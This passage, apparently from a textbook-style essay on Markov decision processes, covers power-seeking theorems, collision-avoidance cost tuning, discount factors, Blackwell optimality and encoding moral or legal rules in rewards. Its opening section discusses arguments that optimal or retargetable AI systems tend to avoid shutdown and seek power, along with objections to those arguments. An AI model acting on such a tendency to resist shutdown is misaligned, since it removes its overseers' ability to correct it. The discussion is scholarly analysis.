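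One objection is that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They reply that researchers are working to bring learned policies closer to optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a stronger reply in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption of optimality. Their result requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the system from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose a clumsy robot picks the best of the three resting places 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. It switches off with a probability of 0.6 in a third of the arrangements and 0.2 in the rest, so it still usually stays on. The result does not apply to a robot that switches off regardless of its reward, because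 changing the reward cannot redirect it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents this extension as the step from optimal policies to learned ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. He points out that a tendency to keep options open is much weaker than a willingness to disempower humanity to keep them open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the first leads to the second through the accumulation of resources at others' expense.

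His second objection replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless standby states that the robot can enter but never leave. With 98 standby states and two parking spaces, the same count would make standby optimal in 98% of arrangements. Either this is right and designers can remove the danger by adding standby states, or a sensible agent would treat all the standby states alike. In the second case, we could learn little about shutdown from counting states in the first place, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides them up.

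The third objection is that rearranged rewards are not the rewards a system is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, because there are many other crimes he could commit against her, but it is not luck that he helps. The extension to suboptimal systems does not answer this objection, because it also counts parameter settings without accounting for how likely each is. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Counting rearrangements cannot settle the remaining dispute over how often those attempts produce a reward that favours avoiding shutdown.

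Thorstad also doubts that modern systems would take an incomplete objective literally. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a system can draw on considerations missing from its stated goal, although a conversational answer is weak evidence of how the system would act under strong pressure to score well. In contrast, considerations left out of the rewards and transition probabilities have no effect on a policy computed by value iteration.

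### Revising the costs of a collision-avoidance system

The designers of ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system, had to deal with this problem. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the successor to TCAS, a system already on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) models an encounter as an MDP whose state includes the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they come close horizontally, and the advice already given. Dynamic programming then produces a table of costs for each possible piece of advice, and the aircraft's computer consults this table in flight.

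A near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. Alerts and changes of advice carry small ones, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them needlessly or contradicts itself. The table's recommendations depend on the ratio of these penalties. If the penalty for a near collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, an alert is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. The calculation gives an optimal table for any ratio, so it does not show which ratio is right.

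The developers therefore ran each table through many simulated encounters, measured collision risk and unwanted alerts separately, adjusted the costs and computed a new table. The FAA began flight tests in 2013. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes tuning the system for safety, fit with normal air traffic and acceptability to pilots.

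Formal verification provided a check that did not depend on the costs. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) identified the geometric configurations in which each piece of advice is provably safe, under explicit assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared these with a version of the real table and found states where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. An optimal table can contain such states because minimising expected cost allows a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts.

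Regulators did not rely on optimality either. The FAA bases its approval of equipment on minimum performance standards that the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE jointly published in 2018 for the version meant for large aircraft. These standards specify the logic and the tests that equipment has to pass.

The courier's owner could use the method on a small scale by having someone follow the robot, count the pedestrians who have to jump aside, and decide how bad each incident is. If the harm is more than 0.55 per fast step, entering it in the table will make value iteration produce a policy of driving slowly.

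## Is the discount factor a fact, a value judgement or a convenience?

Someone who has corrected the rewards and transition probabilities still has to choose γ. A value below one makes the Bellman operator a contraction, but γ also determines how much later rewards and harms count. Value iteration converges whether γ is 0.99 or 0.9, but with yearly steps, a harm a century away has a weight of 0.37 in the first case and 0.00003 in the second.

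The choice can reverse the policy. Take the courier whose repairs succeed with probability 0.1 per step. From "working", always driving slowly is worth 1/(1 − γ), and always driving fast is worth

2(1 − 0.9γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.4γ)].

Fast driving is better when 2(1 − 0.9γ) exceeds 1 − 0.4γ, which happens when γ is below 1/1.4, or about 0.714.

| γ | Always slow | Always fast | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
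| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.75 | fast |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 3.43 | fast |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 4.12 | slow |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 5.94 | slow |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 36.09 | slow |

The fast robot earns more at first and loses time to repairs later, and a low γ gives those repairs little weight. In the original table, where repair takes one step, fast driving is optimal at every γ. Solving a model at several values of γ takes little computation and shows whether the choice matters.

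### Three reasons to discount

One reason to discount is that the process may stop. As in Shapley's games, a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step has the same effect on expected totals as discounting by γ. γ is then an estimate of a fact. A firm whose delivery contracts last ten steps on average has evidence for γ = 0.9. With slow repairs, fast driving would be optimal only if contracts lasted fewer than 3.5 steps on average.

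Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. If customers in the original courier table cancel with probability 0.2 after a fast step and 0.1 after any other, always driving fast is worth 8.33 from "working", less than the 10 from driving slowly. With a constant γ of 0.9, always driving fast would be worth 13.79. Using the chance of ending to justify discounting also requires that everything the objective covers stops at that point. A cancelled contract stops the robot's earnings but not the pain of a pedestrian it has injured, so the chance of cancellation is no reason to give that pain less weight.

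People may also prefer rewards sooner. For money, an interest rate ρ corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5% a year gives γ ≈ 0.952. This value is also close to a fact, since money received today can earn interest. For someone's own pleasures, the evidence for the discount factor is what that person chooses. Rawat explains that economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. Neither interest rates nor a designer's impatience obviously settles how much to discount an injury to somebody else.

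Finally, γ can be a convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when nothing in the task itself calls for one. It keeps infinite sums finite, makes T a contraction, and reduces the noise in policy-gradient estimates, though it adds some bias. None of this is evidence that later rewards matter less, so such a γ should be judged by how well the resulting policy does on the undiscounted objective. When Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small grid world, values below about 0.83 led to policies with a worse average reward, and higher values slowed learning. The critical value differed between environments, even within one family, and is hard to determine in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher also ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy forever because someone misspecified the criterion.

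Discounting can have several reasons at once. If a contract ends with probability 0.02 per step and its owner multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, then γ = 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. Reporting the two factors separately lets others check the probability against records and debate the preference.

The discount factor also has no meaning without the length of a step, as Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. A γ of 0.99 per month is 0.886 per year, which gives a harm a century away a weight of about 0.000006. Small changes in γ also have large effects when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by 11%.

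### The case for a constant factor

A constant discount factor reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion with each further step of delay. According to Rawat, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived this rule in 1960 from two conditions on preferences, stationarity and impatience. Stationarity means that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Impatience means preferring an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one.

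Suppose a plan's value is a weighted sum of its rewards, with weight d₀ now, d₁ after one step, and so on. This assumes that the worth of a reward does not depend on the rewards before and after it. If someone is indifferent between 9 now and 10 one step later, then 9d₀ = 10d₁. Stationarity means they remain indifferent when both rewards come a step later, so 9d₁ = 10d₂. Then d₁/d₀ and d₂/d₁ are both 0.9. The same argument gives the same ratio for every later step, and impatience requires that ratio to be below one.

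These conditions determine the form of discounting but not the value of γ, since any γ between 0 and 1 satisfies them. Pitis cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found little empirical support for this model of discounting as an account of human behaviour. He argues that this doesn't refute the model as a standard of rationality, since people regularly violate other such standards too.

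The economist Robert Strotz gave a different argument in 1955. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the problem he studied with an example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Weighting a payment t days away by 1/(1 + t) produces this reversal. With a constant γ, the choice depends only on whether γ exceeds 100/110, however far away the payments are.

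Strotz showed that among weights that depend only on the delay, constant proportional discounting is the only kind that never makes someone abandon a plan merely because time has passed. In a version for agents that act in discrete steps, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses at different times are proportional to one another over the dates still to come. Weights that depend on the date itself can also meet this condition. For example, an agent is time-consistent if it counts every reward equally up to a fixed date and ignores all later rewards.

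An agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time can end up with nothing. In a version of Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on with each step it waits. If the agent considers only the current step and the next, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. If it instead considers all future steps and discounts them with γ = 0.9, it waits twice and takes 3/4.

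The Bellman operator T relies on this kind of consistency, because multiplying the next state's value by γ makes sense only if the agent will rank its options then as it ranks them now. But a consistent agent can still neglect the future. At γ = 0.1, it never changes its plans but gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few steps away.

### Discounting that depends on the action

Pitis asks what form of discounting follows from rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Four of his seven axioms are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The other three are:

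- Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- An agent ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
- Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first plan forever, as n grows.

Consider an agent about to take action a in state s. It has one utility scale for its possible later plans before it acts and another afterwards. Because both scales rank all plans and gambles over plans identically, they can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The utility of taking a and then following a plan is therefore

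R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the plan from the next state).

Here R shifts the zero point and Γ changes the unit. The formula looks like a Bellman equation, but the axioms do not require Γ to be the same for every state and action. Γ can even exceed one for some of them, provided that rewards still fade in the long run.

Earlier work by Meyer and Epstein concluded that no discount factor can exceed one, because if an action with a factor of 1.1 could be repeated any number of times before a fixed sequence of events, the sequence's utility would grow without limit. Pitis answers that many sequences are impossible, such as a chess player making the same opening move forever, and that a rational agent needs no preferences about them.

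Pitis's main example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. He also assigns utilities to several routes that combine the paths, and shows that no three-state model with a fixed γ fits all the utilities.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. With a fixed γ, the utility of staying on a path for one more step and then leaving is (1 − γ) times the utility of staying forever plus γ times the utility of leaving at once. Suppose the utilities on the middle path are 0 for staying forever, 80 for leaving at once and 72 for leaving one step later. Then γ must be 0.9. If the same three utilities are 50, 70 and 60 on the high path, γ must be 0.5. Neither set of utilities is obviously irrational, and a Γ that differs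 between the paths fits both.

Pitis also proves that a fixed γ can still produce the right optimal policy. For any γ below one, exactly one reward function assigns the true utilities to the optimal policy and to every one-step departure from it. However, the formula for these rewards contains the optimal utilities, so a designer would need to know them already. The resulting model can also rank suboptimal policies incorrectly, which matters because learned policies are rarely optimal.

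### Does later welfare count for less?

All of these arguments concern one agent's preferences. When the rewards stand for other people's welfare, setting γ below one means counting a person's suffering for less because it happens later.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick had argued earlier that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. If we discount lives at γ = 0.99 per year, preventing one death today outweighs preventing 150 deaths in 500 years, which is hard to accept.

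Some reasons for discounting are compatible with Ramsey's principle. One is that humanity may go extinct, in which case future people will never exist. The 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason, which gives welfare a century away a weight of 0.90. Another reason applies if rewards are in money. Suppose people become 2% richer each year, and an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. In a century people will be 7.2 times as rich, so an extra dollar will do only 0.14 times as much good. Someone who agrees with Ramsey can accept that weight for dollars. But if the rewards already measure welfare, applying it would count the growth twice.

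The economist William Nordhaus objected that the Stern Review's rate did not fit observed interest rates and saving. He used 1.5% a year, which gives welfare a century away a weight of 0.23. This approach is appealing because it relies on people's actual behaviour instead of an economist's moral views. But market data mostly reflect how living people trade off their own consumption, and people not yet born take no part in markets.

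A more philosophical reply is that refusing to discount demands too much. If a sacrifice today brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever, the undiscounted benefits eventually exceed any finite cost, so each generation would have to make enormous sacrifices. Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may give their own generation some priority. Derek Parfit answered that this limits what morality can demand of a generation but does not make later suffering less important. I don't think either position supports a particular discount rate, because a limit on sacrifice does not determine an annual percentage. Such a limit also does not excuse seriously harming people who live later.

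There is also a mathematical objection to treating all generations alike. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no ranking of infinite welfare streams can do this while also being continuous in the sup norm and ranking a stream higher whenever some generation is better off and none is worse off. If the future is finite, adding up welfare without discounting meets all three conditions.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that different moral theories may call for different discount functions. Averaging these functions can make preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose half of a committee favours 0.99 per step and the other half 0.9, and the committee always averages the two weights. Offered a reward of 1 now or 1.03 a step later, it takes the 1, because the later reward is worth only 1.03 × 0.945 = 0.97. If both rewards are fifty steps further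 away, the more patient half dominates the average and the committee plans to wait for the 1.03, but once the fifty steps have passed, it takes the 1 instead.

The same average causes no reversal if it reflects uncertainty about a fact. If the chance of the process ending is either 1% or 10% per step, with equal probability, then a process that has survived fifty steps almost certainly has the lower chance, so waiting still looks right when the time comes. Survival provides no such evidence about which half of the committee is right.

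### Policies that are optimal for every γ near one

One can avoid choosing a specific γ by looking for a policy that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and one. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy, now called Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A fixed policy's values solve a system of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In any state, the difference between two policies' values is therefore either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since only finitely many policies pick one action per state, their rankings stop changing above some γ below one, and a policy that is optimal above that point stays optimal.

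For the courier with slow repairs, the value of slow driving minus that of fast driving is

(1.4γ − 1) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.4γ)].

This is zero only at γ = 1/1.4, so always driving slowly is Blackwell-optimal. In general, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, and the same policy stays optimal within each one. Dewanto and Gallagher add that one policy can be optimal on two separate segments but not between them, so raising γ slightly does not always improve the policy.

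If the last threshold were known, solving an ordinary discounted model above it would be enough. But the threshold can be extremely close to one. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues report in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) that 1/(1 − threshold) can grow like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, this is about a million, and the number of rounds of value iteration grows at least in proportion to it. Values of γ very close to one also cause rounding problems, because the differences between good policies become tiny compared with the values themselves. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe another method that solves a series of linear programs in polynomial time, but they knew of no available implementation.

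If two policies earn the same undiscounted total, Blackwell optimality favours the one that earns it earlier. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this preference to shorten the reasoning of language models. A correct answer earns 1, and a discount on the reasoning tokens makes a late correct answer worth less than an early one. The paper proves that, within a finite set of policies, a γ close enough to one selects those with the highest accuracy and, among these, those with the shortest correct answers. In experiments on mathematical problems, discounting shortened answers substantially without reducing accuracy.

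A lower γ would trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose a model can reason for 300 tokens and always be right, or for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The longer answer has the higher discounted return only if γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8, which requires γ to be above 0.9989. Here γ is a training device, but choosing it also involves a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

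Blackwell optimality also does not account for how long a permanent gain takes to repay its cost. Suppose a firm can buy an upgrade that costs 1,000 and adds 0.01 to every later reward. Buying it is Blackwell-optimal because the discounted gains exceed the cost for every γ above about 0.99999. Even without discounting, the firm needs 100,000 steps to recover the money, and it makes a loss on the upgrade if it closes sooner. This is the problem of excessive sacrifice again, and it arises because using Blackwell optimality to avoid choosing a γ amounts to assuming unlimited patience.

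Maximising the average reward per step leaves out even more, because nothing that happens in a finite time affects the long-run average. An upgrade that costs 1,000 and one that costs a million give the same average, whereas Blackwell optimality at least picks the cheaper one. A single accident does not change the average, however many people it kills. In a task that ends, every policy has a long-run average of zero, so success and failure score the same. Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this by letting the task restart, so that the average covers many attempts.

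Neither criterion can replace a γ that represents a real chance that the process will end. If the courier's repairs are slow and its contract ends with probability 0.3 after each step, both criteria recommend driving slowly, even though driving fast earns more on average before the contract ends (3.43 rather than 3.33).

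## Can moral and legal requirements be written into the model?

If the discount factor can encode a view about future people, perhaps the rewards and states can encode the rest of morality. In *From computational ethics to morality*, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) treat a person as an agent in an MDP, and a policy as a set of ethical guidelines of the form "in this situation, do that". They conclude from the existence of an optimal policy that "an objective ethic exists", and that people can follow it and learn it from experience.

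### From an optimal policy to an objective ethic

The argument has four steps:

1. The situations people face form an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one.
2. A bounded reward measures the moral worth of each action in each state.
3. People ought to maximise the expected discounted sum of this reward.
4. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state and needs no memory.

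It follows that a simple rule gives a right action in every situation. The argument is valid, and its last step is a theorem. But the theorem also holds for a wrong reward, as the example of the courier with reversed rewards showed, so we cannot use it to identify a right policy until someone has supplied the right reward.

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho attribute moral disagreement between cultures to differences in their rewards. Each culture then has its own optimal policy, as a relativist would expect. The optimal policy is objective only in the sense that the shortest route to a bank is objective, since the route is the same whether one is going to deposit money or to rob the bank.

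They suggest either dopamine or survival as the reward. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and they also use it to justify the assumption that rewards are bounded. But they mention that it helps to explain addiction too, so a policy that maximises it could be far from ethical. There may well be a fact about which policy gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but whether people ought to put survival above everything else is a moral question. If enslaving half of humanity raised that chance slightly, the survival-maximising policy would include it.

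The claim that people can learn the optimal policy rests on the convergence of Q-learning and on the policy gradient theorem. Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which for a moral learner would include every possible atrocity. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of the expected reward, but following it may not lead to the best policy.

### Is there one scale of moral worth?

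A single bounded reward sets an exchange rate between any harm and any benefit. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) give the example of counting an injury as −10 and a death as −100. Ten injuries are then as bad as one death, which they think is counterintuitive. Other finite numbers would change the exchange rate but not remove it.

One alternative is strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, which compares policies by harm first and by earnings only if the harm is equal. Suppose a robot can stay in the depot, which does no harm and earns 0, drive slowly, which does no harm and earns 1, or drive fast, which does 1 unit of harm and earns 10. Under strict priority, a policy that drives slowly but has a one in ten thousand chance of driving fast is worse than staying in the depot. If a single reward instead subtracts 1,000 from earnings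 for each unit of harm, the same policy is worth about 0.9, which is better than staying in the depot. With a larger weight on harm, the two methods still disagree when the chance of driving fast is small enough.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a single reward can rank all policies in the same way as a combination of several rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum. This rules out giving one reward strict priority over another, except in simple cases such as rewards that always agree or always conflict. It also rules out maximising one reward subject to a minimum level of another. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955. He showed that if each person and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

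Strict priority isn't obviously better, though, because a robot that puts avoiding harm strictly first will never leave the depot if even slow driving carries a tiny risk of injury.

Adding up worth over time is a further assumption. Suppose the courier robot serves one of two districts each day, and each visit is worth 1 to the district it serves. With γ = 0.9, always serving the north gives the north a discounted total of 10 and the south nothing. Tossing a coin each day gives each district 5 on average. Someone who wants the worse-off district to do as well as possible will prefer the coin. But in an MDP, tossing a coin between two actions is optimal only if both actions are optimal, so any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes always serving the north optimal. Taking turns is nearly as fair, at 5.26 and 4.74, but the robot needs to remember whose turn it is.

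Moral requirements depend on the past in many other ways. Whether picking up a parcel is theft depends on who owns it, and whether someone should help a neighbour move house may depend on a promise made last month. Adding such facts to the state restores the Markov property, but tracking twenty promises, each either open or settled, multiplies the number of states by more than a million.

### The reward hypothesis

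Many researchers nevertheless think that a single reward is general enough. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe this reward hypothesis as a background assumption of reinforcement learning. It is the claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. (Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho quote almost the same words as a statement of the "dopamine reward hypothesis", but a claim about what goals are is different from a claim about what certain neurons do.)

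The best defence of the hypothesis starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility. Pitis added conditions about time and derived a reward with a discount that can vary. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh later found a simpler set of conditions, and Bowling and co-authors extended the approach to tasks that end and to average reward. If rationality requires these conditions, a rational moral agent must have a reward function, even if nobody has written it down.

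However, some of the conditions are moral commitments. Continuity, for example, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is earning one extra euro, B is the status quo and C is a stranger's death, continuity implies that a small enough risk of the death is worth taking for the euro. Defenders can reply that people accept such trades whenever they drive across town to save a little money. Critics can answer that some acts, such as torture, are wrong for reasons other than the risks they carry.

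Another condition, independence, implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either of them. Someone who would rather toss a coin between the two districts than always serve the same one rejects this condition. The axioms state what a person must accept to have a reward function, but it doesn't follow that every reasonable moral view accepts them.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

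Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible histories. For each kind of task, they prove that in some cases no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current step) expresses what Alice wants.

One of their examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A traffic convention has the same structure. Suppose a robot alternates between two streets and can keep left or right on each. Alice accepts either side, as long as the robot keeps to the same side on both streets. Whatever the reward, the value of a policy is a number x for its choice on the first street plus a number y for its choice on the second. Therefore

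[x(left) + y(left)] + [x(right) + y(right)] = [x(left) + y(right)] + [x(right) + y(left)].

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both of the others. Alice can solve the problem by choosing a side in advance, as countries do, or by including in the state which side the robot last used.

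Such failures also occur outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. They also give efficient algorithms, based on linear programming, that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does. These algorithms work only when the environment is known. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

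*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* describes a class of instructions called modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an owner might tell the courier to make sure it can always return to the depot. With a known map, the owner can list the streets that have no way back and penalise entering them. If a bridge closes, the list is out of date, although the instruction hasn't changed. In any one environment some reward is equivalent to the instruction, but no single reward is equivalent to it in every environment. Such instructions are often useful for safety, because a robot that avoids risky places depends less on an accurate model than one that only avoids accidents.

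The same paper notes that any single policy that picks one action per state and uses no memory can be made optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action it picks and 0 for every other action. So these theorems do not rule out a complete moral rulebook being the solution to an MDP. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so solving the MDP adds nothing to ethics. The theorems matter more for systems that learn imperfectly, because the reward must then also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

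### A fine is a price

Legal rules may seem easier to write down than moral ones. Unlike a harm left out by oversight, a known offence can be in the table from the start. Suppose the law forbids the courier to drive fast, the fine is 50, and the police detect 1% of fast steps. The expected fine is 0.5 per fast step, so starting from "working", always driving fast is worth

(2 − 0.5)/0.145 = 10.34.

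Always driving slowly is worth 10, so under the model-optimal policy the robot breaks the law whenever it can. The fine lowers the expected reward by as much as a toll of 0.5 that the robot pays every time.

Gary Becker's economic analysis of crime, published in 1968, treats offenders in much the same way. This is useful for working out how high a fine must be to deter someone. Here, the expected fine has to exceed 0.55, so with 1% detection the fine has to exceed 55. But this threshold depends on what customers pay the robot. If they start paying 1 more for each fast step, the fine has to exceed 155. The robot also gains by avoiding the police. If detection is only 0.1% in the back streets, always driving fast there is worth 13.45.

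A prohibition is supposed to work differently, because a driver who can easily afford the fine still has no right to exceed the speed limit. The direct way to represent this is to remove "fast" from the list of available actions. The Bellman operator then takes its maximum over a shorter list and is still a contraction, and value iteration converges to 10. The robot obeys the limit regardless of the price of petrol, the chance of detection or the customers' impatience.

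A large enough penalty can have the same effect on an action that the robot can always avoid. All its policies are worth between 0 and 20 before penalties, so a penalty above 20 applied to every fast step ensures that driving fast is never optimal. This doesn't work for events that are only possible. If each slow step has a one in a million chance of injuring someone and the penalty for an injury is 10,000, the expected penalty is only 0.01 per step, and the robot keeps driving. Removing every action that could cause an injury would leave it unable to move. Someone has to decide how much risk of this kind is acceptable.

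### A budget is not a ban

Constrained MDPs are a common way to set such a limit. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a constrained MDP as an MDP with the usual reward and one or more separate costs. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most a given limit.

Suppose each fast step has a cost of 1. Under "always fast", starting from "working", the expected discounted number of fast steps is 1/0.145 = 6.90. Let the authorities demand that the robot's owner halve this to 3.45. If n is the expected discounted number of fast steps, the value of any policy from "working" is

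10 + 0.55n,

so the best policy uses the whole budget and is worth 11.90. One way to achieve this is to drive fast with a probability of 0.41 at every working step.

| How the rule enters the model | Optimal share of fast steps while working | Value from "working" |
|---|---|---|
| no rule | 100% | 13.79 |
| fine of 50, 1% detection | 100% | 10.34 |
| budget of 3.45 | 41% | 11.90 |
| fast driving removed | 0% | 10.00 |

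If fast driving is illegal, a robot that does it on 41% of its working steps is breaking the law, even though it meets the constraint exactly. The constraint bans fast driving only if the budget is zero. Any larger budget applies only on average, so the robot can exceed it on some runs and make up for it on others.

The optimal policy is random because the budget falls between the amounts used by the only two policies that always take the same action in "working". Always driving slowly uses none of the budget, and always driving fast uses twice the budget. Memory can partly replace randomness. If the robot drives fast on its first four working steps and slowly ever after, n is 3.21 and the policy is worth 11.77.

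The best policy also depends on where the robot starts. A robot that starts in "broken" has to wait a step before it can drive, so the same budget allows it to drive fast on 46% of its working steps instead of 41%. Bellman's principle of optimality fails here because the right action also depends on how much of the budget is left. The Bellman equation applies again only if the state includes the remaining budget.

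A fine cannot produce the same result. The optimal policy switches from always fast to always slow at an expected fine of 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is equally good, so a share of 41% is no better than any other.

Kolker and colleagues exclude randomised policies from their method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. That claim is too strong as a general principle, since a lottery can be the fairest way to allocate something that can't be divided. But fairness is no reason for the courier to decide at random whether to break a traffic law.

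### Norms as weights, constraints and reasons

Researchers in machine ethics have tried several ways of combining a task with moral norms. One is to build the norms into the reward. Kolker and colleagues describe an approach of this kind, called ethical embedding, in which Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors start from a reward for the task and adjust penalties and praise until the agents learn ethical policies. In the courier's case, any penalty above 0.55 per fast step would be enough. The result is an ordinary reward, so the convergence theorem applies unchanged. Finding a large enough penalty is difficult because the size needed depends on everything else in the model.

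Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems, another approach, keeps the task reward separate and requires the policy to satisfy a moral principle. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty for breaking the principle, but Kolker and colleagues point out that there may be no policy that satisfies it. For example, a principle that forbids all risk to pedestrians rules out both of the courier's speeds if each carries some risk. The method then gives no guidance on which speed is less bad.

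In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write the constraint in deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A typical obligation is to have a probability of at least 0.5 of reaching the goal without falling into the pit. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation. It then changes the action in one state at a time, but only if the change raises the value and the obligation still holds.

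They prove that without random exploration this procedure ends at a local optimum, meaning a policy that no single permitted change can improve, but which may not be the best permitted policy. Suppose a robot passes two corners. Taking a corner fast carries a 1% risk of an accident, and the total risk must not exceed 1%. Going fast gains 1 at the first corner and 3 at the second. If the initial policy is to take the first corner fast and the second slowly, speeding up at the second breaks the limit and slowing down at the first loses value. The procedure stops there, although swapping the two speeds would gain 2.

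Makarova and Abbas saw this happen in a model with only six states. Occasional random changes sometimes helped the algorithm escape. In one of their tests, the best setting reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs. Without constraints the problem doesn't arise, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing what it does in a single state.

Their logic depends on rewards more than it appears to. It obliges an agent to bring about whatever holds when the agent acts optimally, so every obligation depends on some unstated reward. Makarova and Abbas notice that this is circular. If no step-by-step reward can express a norm, someone must specify the best histories in another way, and that specification already contains the norm.

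Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, thinks putting ethics into the reward fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. In her alternative, the robot learns which facts are reasons for or against an action. For example, when a robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge, someone standing on the bridge is a reason not to push past and knock them into the river, and someone drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue. When the robot overlooks a reason, a human judge or a group of stakeholders corrects it, and it adds the reason to its list.

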